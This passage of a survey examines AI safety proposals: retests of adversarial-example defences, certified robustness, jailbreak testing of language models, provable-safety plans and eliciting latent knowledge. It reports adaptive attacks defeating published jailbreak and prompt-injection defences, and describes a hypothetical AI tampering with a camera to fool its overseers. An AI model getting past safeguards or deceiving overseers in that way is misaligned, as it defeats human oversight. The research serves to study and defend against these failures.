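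Buhl and colleagues described the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques". Even if researchers establish the other premises, the argument applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage, and they thought this probably wouldn't be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hoped to use it for earlier, carefully contained systems that could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

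## Defences against inputs designed to cause errors

Debate training is too new for outsiders to have spent long trying to break it, but researchers have been trying to break image recognition models for much longer. Over the past decade, researchers have built hundreds of these models to resist images altered to fool them, and others have repeatedly retested whether they do. The retests are probably the best-measured record of safety claims that failed when someone else checked them.

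An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Typically, an attacker takes a photograph that a classifier gets right and makes changes too slight for a person to notice, and the classifier then gets it wrong. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A common rule lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 of the full range. An ordinary classifier gets about 95 per cent of the unaltered pictures right and almost none of the altered ones.

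Attackers usually calculate the change. They use the gradient of the classifier's error to find whether raising or lowering each number in the input would increase the error. They then move all the numbers slightly in the directions that increase it, keep each within the limit, and repeat.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, mention two explanations for why such changes exist. Early work treated them as blind spots in the network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they arise because networks behave largely linearly, so many tiny effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat scores 5. If random noise moves each number up or down by 0.031, most of the effects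 cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.17. An attacker who moves each number by the same amount, but always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 0.031 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.5, to −4.5. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

### The first retest

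Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network and did not rely on a proof. Six failed completely and one partly. Because they tested every defence of this kind at the conference, nobody could accuse them of picking weak targets, though they did include one method for detecting adversarial examples that its inventors had not intended as a defence.

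All seven defences made the gradient useless without removing the harmful changes. Some rounded the colour values, which leaves no gradient to follow. Others altered the picture at random, so the gradient was different each time, or put it through so many steps of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The inventors had mostly tested their defences with attacks that follow the gradient, and these attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to find the harmful changes.

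In its inventors' own tests, one defence kept 80 per cent accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, but only 67 per cent against adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so the first test must have been too weak. The inventors of another defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

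Both defences whose claims survived used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples. The inventors of one had tested it with a strong attack and correctly claimed only about 16 per cent accuracy, even for changes half the usual size.

### Rules for testing

In February 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out rules for such tests. The group included people who had broken defences and people who had developed adversarial training. Their main recommendations were:

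- State what the attacker wants, knows and can do.
- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Keep secret only things that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system, as with a cryptographic key.
- Carry out an adaptive evaluation, in which the testers study this particular defence and design attacks to defeat all of it.
- Use attacks that differ in kind, and run them until more effort makes no difference.
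- Report how accurate the system is when nobody is attacking it.
- Release the code and the trained model so that others can check the result.

The same rules apply to critics. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues also listed checks that can expose a faulty test. One is to confirm that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker may make very large changes. An attacker who can change every colour value by up to half its range can turn any picture uniform grey, so a classifier with ten classes can be right only about a tenth of the time. One defence reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy at this limit, in a graph its inventors presented as evidence that their test was sound.

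They warned against treating their list as a guarantee, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences did not. They also thought this kind of testing was worthwhile even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the failure, and a deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

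### The second retest

Researchers took up the central rule quickly. Almost no defences had gone through adaptive tests in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Some papers, such as *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), came to include an item-by-item answer to the 2019 checklist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then studied whether the better tests had produced better defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The table shows some results from both studies, but its rows are not comparable because the pictures and the permitted changes vary.

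| Defence | Retested | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding colours as ones and zeros, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Combining classifiers with an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Combining deliberately different classifiers | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
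| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| A separate detector for each class | 2020 | 55% | 37% |
| Blending the picture with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The original testers usually knew they should adapt their attacks, but did not adapt them well enough. Many reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without asking how the new defence differed. Others stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the combination of deliberately different classifiers from 48 to 10 per cent just by running a standard attack with more and larger steps.

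The defence with separate detectors was a less clear-cut case. Its inventors seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. But the attack the inventors used to test it aimed to fool more detectors than necessary, which wasted part of the permitted change to the input. An attack with a better goal lowered the defence's accuracy to 37 per cent, and further effort hardly lowered it any more.

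Some defences made classifiers less robust when added to adversarial training. Adversarial training alone usually gave this sort of classifier more than 40 per cent accuracy under attack, but adding the third defence from the bottom of the table reduced that to almost zero. These defences had weakened the attack used in training, and a classifier trained on examples generated by a weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one.

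These results are unusually solid, because Tramèr and colleagues kept to each defence's stated threat model and the inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results. The inventors of the other defence did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen failures out of thirteen do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Nor did they claim that the ideas were worthless. One defence trained its classifier on pictures with many pixels removed and then reconstructed, and the classifier was slightly robust even without the rest of the defence.

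Researchers who tested several defences with their own attacks concluded that no automatic tool can replace a person who studies the defence. AutoAttack, a leading tool, had been tried on four of these defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while the researchers' attacks succeeded completely. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the stricter standard for testing defences has greatly reduced the number of poor ones that get attention, and adversarial training is one of the few defences to have kept any advantage under it.

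### Training on the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed the version of adversarial training that lasted. They described it as a contest:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, θ the network's weights and L the error. The inner part finds the most harmful change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed pictures. Developers can only approximate the inner part, so the method gives no proof of safety, but it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker.

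Madry and colleagues' network classified 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under their strongest attack. They published the code and invited other researchers to break it, and a year later Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure. Accuracy under attack has improved slowly since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. Someone who studied that model and designed an attack for it might lower its accuracy further.

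Bunzel's main subject is the safety tax. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures right, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 classes.

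A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to other changes, such as large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing ten such networks with several kinds of change exposed failures that testing with only one kind had missed.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the answer. For a very simple classifier, the proof needs only school geometry. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers and answers "cat" if 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above zero. The input (2, 1) scores 10, and its distance from the line where the answer changes is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2, so no change shorter than 2 can alter the answer.

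Large networks have no such formula. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. They proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

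R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the noisy copies come out as "dog", which leaves at most 10 per cent for any other answer. R is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker could change any 1,000 colour values by 5 levels out of 255, a change of size 0.62, and the answer would still be "dog". (People can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.)

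The certificate doesn't cover every change that is too small for people to notice. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and brightening all of them by a single level is a change of size √150,528/255, or about 1.5. That is larger than the certified size, although nobody would notice it and the classifier would very likely still answer "dog". The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the picture shows a wolf, the certificate only guarantees that the classifier will still answer "dog" after small changes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that exploits both gaps. It makes changes that are larger than the certified size but still invisible to people, and the resulting wrong answer gets its own certificate.

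Certificates for larger changes need more noise, which costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Size of change covered | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues judged that the best defences without proofs were often far more robust than those with proofs, as far as anyone could estimate. They still preferred proofs where available, because a correct proof guarantees a minimum level of robustness that no later attack can reduce. Such a proof shows much less than a proof that a whole AI system is safe.

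### Language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. It can be as long and strange as the attacker likes, because the change doesn't need to be invisible. Defenders therefore have no natural limit to train or certify against, like the limit of 8 levels out of 255 on changes to each pixel in an image.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues re-examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past them with stronger adaptive attacks. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not.

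The full report in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they target. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than passing it is that a model is safe. FAR.AI itself calls the result for the two stronger models "not a certificate of safety".

Defenders can still point to improvement. Timm and colleagues write that, after more than a year of work on layered protections, the safeguards on the two stronger models are imperfect but have proved much harder to get past than those on their predecessors. A safeguard's standing can also change quickly, as it did with Claude Fable 5. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak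 and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The model withstood FAR.AI's tests a few weeks after Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

### The attacker's cost and the user's risk

Defenders also argue that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable, if it makes attacks expensive. FAR.AI measures robustness by the cost of an attack. It estimated that finding a jailbreak that works across a whole subject would cost less than $300 for each of the two weaker models. For the two stronger ones, it would probably cost more than $14,000 with the same tools, if such a jailbreak exists.

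Athalye and colleagues rejected a version of this argument in 2018, writing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their point holds for an attacker who has a copy of the network and can run it in private for as long as necessary. It is less convincing for a model that people can reach only through its developer, because each attempt costs money and may alert the developer. But the cost protects the public much less if the attacker can switch to an equally capable model with weaker defences, or if someone who has paid to find a jailbreak shares it.

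The other reply is that few users face an attacker who will try everything. Carlini and colleagues accepted this in their rules, noting that people may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often use this example. They also wrote that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much.

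Bunzel's averages allow a rough estimate of when a robust model is worth using. The 98 robust models for the standard CIFAR-10 test get on average 87.5 per cent of unaltered pictures right and 53.4 per cent under attack. A comparable ordinary model might get 95.1 per cent and zero. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is then the better choice only when attacks make up more than about 12 per cent of the inputs. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.14 per cent, or one input in 700. An app that sorts holiday photographs probably faces attacks at a rate well below either threshold. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon has to worry about much rarer attacks, because a single success could be catastrophic.

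## Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want powerful AI to come with a proof that it won't do serious harm in the world, which is far more ambitious than an image classifier's certificate. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids companies to sell drugs without them.

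The proposal relies on formal verification, which uses a computer to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and a program of about 300 lines can do the checking. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, as with Alice's theorem-proving oracle. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, software would come with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and computer chips, drones and laboratory machines would not run any software without one.

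Tegmark and Omohundro defend the words "only path" with one of Gödel's theorems. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This is correct for a fully described computer, but a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. Even a memory of one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to check one by one. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody can prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but answer that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary could manipulate.

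### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader version of the idea. The group included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
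- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing is too weak for the most dangerous systems. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without a failure. The test would also be weaker evidence of safety if other drivers later became more aggressive around such cars.

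One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. In a simplified version, the specification could be that the machine never makes DNA containing any 50-letter stretch on a list of dangerous sequences. In the world model, orders would arrive as strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and the machine would make exactly the string its control program sends it. The verifier would have to show that the program never sends a forbidden string.

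There are about 10³⁰ possible stretches of 50 letters, too many to test. But suppose the program compares the first 50 letters of an order with the list, moves along one letter, and repeats this to the end, rejecting the order at the first match. Before it starts, it has approved no forbidden stretch, because it has approved nothing. If this is true after some number of comparisons, it is also true after the next one, because the program stops at a match. So it is true when the program reaches the end of any order.

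This short proof covers every possible order, but a customer could still order pieces of 49 letters and join them, or order a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues' much broader specification rejects any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another substance that harms health. For this specification, the world model must describe how molecules cause disease, and the verifier must show that the risk from each order is below a cautious limit.

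### The model and the world

The main objection is that nobody knows how to build such a model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating both for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

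Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a broad check and narrower ones, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. They list the narrow version among their easier goals. Dickson's objection applies to the broad version, although a commenter on Dickson's article replied that the proposal included only the narrow one. A cautious verifier wouldn't need an exact simulation, because it could reject every sequence it can't show to be harmless. But with so little known about the biology, it would probably reject most new medicines too.

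Harms to society are even harder to specify. Dickson's example is a proof that a chatbot's answers won't spread misinformation. The proof would need a world model that predicts where people will post an answer and who will believe it. It would also need a definition of misinformation, which is hard to write because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

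Even when the specification is simple, a proof applies to a symbolic model of the system, which the physical machine may not match. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of that risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Buyers of a verified machine also can't easily tell whether it matches the design in the proof, or whether it has a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

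A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model it assumes is right, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that matters. The overall limit is then 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1 per cent. The table shows how this limit changes when either number is reduced.

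| Limit if the model is right | Chance that the model is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1.0000001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger barely lowers the limit, while making the model ten times as reliable lowers it nearly tenfold. Somebody has to estimate the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong from experience, because it can't be derived from the proof. As with Bengio's guardrail, that estimate may be too low if an AI searches for plans that the verifier wrongly accepts.

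The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the system will meet its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this minimum is 99 per cent for 100 steps but 37 per cent for 10,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

Proponents also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, since a regulator can challenge a written assumption more easily. But in giving this answer, proponents also concede that the guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true.

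Their other reply is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to predict only what will happen if it follows its chosen plan, while a safety proof must cover everything relevant that could happen.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. They add that perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

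### Cautious models

A world model doesn't have to predict everything if it allows for enough possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by everything they might do, and requiring the proof to hold for each possible action.

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs two seconds to stop. The model assumes only that no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second, and doesn't predict whether one will step into the road. A pedestrian more than 6 metres from the car's path can't reach it before the car stops, whatever they do. If someone is closer, the car must already be driving more slowly. At half the speed it stops in one second, and the margin shrinks to 3 metres.

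This proof needs no theory of human behaviour, but the car would have to drive very slowly through most city streets. The proof also fails if someone sprints. Assuming a top speed of 8 metres per second would account for sprinters but raise the margin at full speed to 16 metres. Designers can make the model more likely to be right by allowing for more possibilities, but this makes the system less useful.

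Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that detects signs that the model is wrong, such as a pedestrian moving faster than the limit. A simpler backup system would then take over, since doing nothing isn't safe in a moving car. The approach works best when a few physical limits determine whether an action is safe. It is much harder to find a useful limit on what people might do with a chatbot's advice.

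### The cost of proof and the size of neural networks

Formal verification has a good record where it has been practical. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the work a proof requires has grown steeply with the size of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort behind seL4 as gargantuan.

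Large neural networks are a harder problem, because they consist of billions of learned numbers with no obvious division into parts. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that language models look far too messy to verify easily. They want to use neural networks to discover algorithms and then deploy ordinary code that does the same job. In his talk, Tegmark described a toy example in which an automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for the method it found. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

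Language models can do far more than addition. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might have to reach AGI before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, which might be too late. They hoped that other AI tools could extract the knowledge from outside. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge when the network is more intelligent. He offered no measurements to support this.

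Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but thought that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, which is a complaint about the safety tax. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the work has to be done only once, and that checking each new system should take much less after researchers have written good specifications and built the tools.

Ammann accepts that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may be out of reach, and puts more hope in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller is meant to keep a machine at a certain setting, and x is how far the machine has drifted from it. If each step at least halves the drift, x² falls to at most a quarter of its previous value. This shows that x² can never rise above its starting value, without anyone having to calculate the machine's whole future. For a complicated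 system, engineers can train a second network to find a quantity that always falls in this way. The checker then only has to confirm that it falls at every step the model allows. The certificate applies to the real system only to the extent that the model describes that system accurately.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has reduced the work of writing proofs more than critics could have assumed a few years ago. In November 2025 Tegmark reported results on "vericoding", in which a person supplies a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification; 44 per cent in Rust, which is widely used for ordinary software; and 27 per cent in Lean, which is used mainly for mathematics.

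The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, and count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Single models did less well:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark also reported that success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The 68 per cent was for one model, while the 96 per cent again combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89 per cent, still a large improvement. Most of the vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, but all the models in the table are now more than a year old. Tegmark's group has since taken on a larger project, verifying the messaging app Signal.

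On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood it. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can trust a proof too long for them to read.

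The difficulty of finding proofs is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 2023. The certifiers, however, also had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Two independent tools compared his theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, and the statements matched. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before anyone could prove it. But there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to do no harm, and the vericoding tests don't measure progress towards one, because they supply the specification.

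### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

A program can meet its specification and still fail to do what its author wanted, even when the task is simple. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

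Researchers repeated an earlier team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of simple coding problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs stated no requirement for the result, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9 per cent had a requirement that referred to a separately written specification. The earlier method was never meant to prove that programs give the right answer in general, so it would be a mistake to read the 99.1 per cent as the share of programs proved correct.

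Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose requirements don't refer to the specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the likely cause in many cases, though a failed test doesn't prove that the specification was weak. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when they inspected a small sample of successful vericoding solutions. In about 9 per cent, the specification was too weak, and in another 15 per cent, an AI had translated it badly from another language.

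*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and proposes that AI help people write specifications as well as code. Software can check a specification for errors of form, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a well-formed specification can still express the wrong relation. A better check is to test the specification on answers that people know to be right or wrong and see whether it accepts only the right ones. This works well when the program's task is to find the largest number in a list. To check a specification of harm to a society, people would first have to agree on the examples, and these might not include the harm that a new system causes.

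### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, began in mid-2024. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

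Those aims have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Dalrymple dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems, and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of funding, on problems from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann now directs the programme, which will end in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

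Ammann's plan, published in May 2026, gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely". Neither reason shows that the original idea was technically unsound, and the programme still hopes to extend its methods to energy grids and clinical trials. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money pays for better ways for people to examine them. For now, the programme is mainly trying to make software harder to attack, which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had both considered a worthwhile use of formal verification.

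## What the objections have in common and where the cases differ

Critics have raised dozens of objections to the seven proposals, but nearly all of them take one of six forms:

- Gap: the rule leaves something out, and optimisation finds it.
- Outgrown: the technique works only while the overseers are more capable than the system.
- Missing part: the technique moves the difficulty into a component that nobody knows how to build.
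- Cost: whatever makes the system safe also makes it useless or too expensive.
- New situations: nobody knows how the system will behave outside the conditions of its training.
- Blind spot: the designers tested only the failures they had thought of.

The table shows which objections mattered in each case and what they rested on. "Thought" means a thought experiment, including examples critics worked out by hand, and "events" means things that happened outside any study. A dash means the objection played little part.

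| Proposal | Gap | Outgrown | Missing part | Cost | New situations | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions and side-effect penalties | thought, experiment | – | thought | thought, experiment | experiment | – |
| Accepting shutdown | thought, proof | thought | thought | proof | thought | – |
| Only answering questions | thought | proof | thought | thought, events | thought | – |
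| Human and AI feedback | experiment, events | experiment | – | – | experiment, events | events |
| Debate | experiment | thought, experiment | thought | – | – | – |
| Defences against altered inputs | experiment | – | – | experiment | experiment | experiment |
| Proofs of safety | thought, experiment | – | thought | thought, events | – | – |

Some objections could be classed as either a gap or a missing part. An objection points to a gap if a better rule would fix the problem, and to a missing part if nobody knows what that rule would be. The program that always returns 0 shows a gap, because its author can write a stricter specification. A proof that a chatbot won't harm society has a missing part, because nobody knows how to write the rule it would need.

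Each proposal replaces what people want with something they can measure or write down, such as a penalty, a score, a judge's verdict or a limit on the change to each pixel, which leaves a gap between the two. The damage depends on how hard a person or system searches for cases where they differ. A classifier that is adequate for holiday photographs can be useless against an attacker who looks for images it misclassifies.

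Repairing a proposal often replaces one objection with another, and the repair is progress only if the new objection is less serious. Alice closed the gaps in her oracle by allowing it only to prove theorems, and Bob then complained that it was useless. Requiring an AI debater to write out every step makes it harder to hide a false one, but it may be unable to write its argument in a form that people can check.

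Only feedback training and the image defences have had years of use or outside testing, which gave people more chance to discover what the designers had missed. The nearly empty blind-spot column is therefore not evidence that the other proposals have fewer blind spots. The evidence in the outgrown column is the least direct. The objection concerns systems more capable than any overseer, and experimenters have had to imitate that gap in capability by using hurried raters and weak judge models.

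### The contest on latent knowledge

These six forms might fit only the cases they came from. A wider test is a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because the AI has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The AI could hardly predict the misleading videos correctly without some internal record of the trick, so its makers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

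They could add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on simple situations where people know what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do well at this. One, the direct translator, puts the AI's own picture of the room into human terms, and the other, the human simulator, predicts what a person who watched the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so correct training data can't separate them. But if the AI later finds a trick that fools people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the data make this worse. If people label 50 of 10,000 examples wrongly, a direct translator that is always right scores 99.5 per cent, while a human simulator can score 100.

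The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, looked for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a situation in which the method might fail, including how the AI works internally, and a bad reporter the method could produce there. The builder may answer that the situation is inconsistent or that the method would still produce the honest reporter. If neither answer succeeds, the builder must propose another method.

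One plausible counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, and "plausible" means only that it is logically and physically possible. But the breaker must also show that the AI understands the question and knowingly gives a plainly wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues chose these rules because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, leaving no time to find another. They also expected to work through simple imaginary cases faster than real systems.

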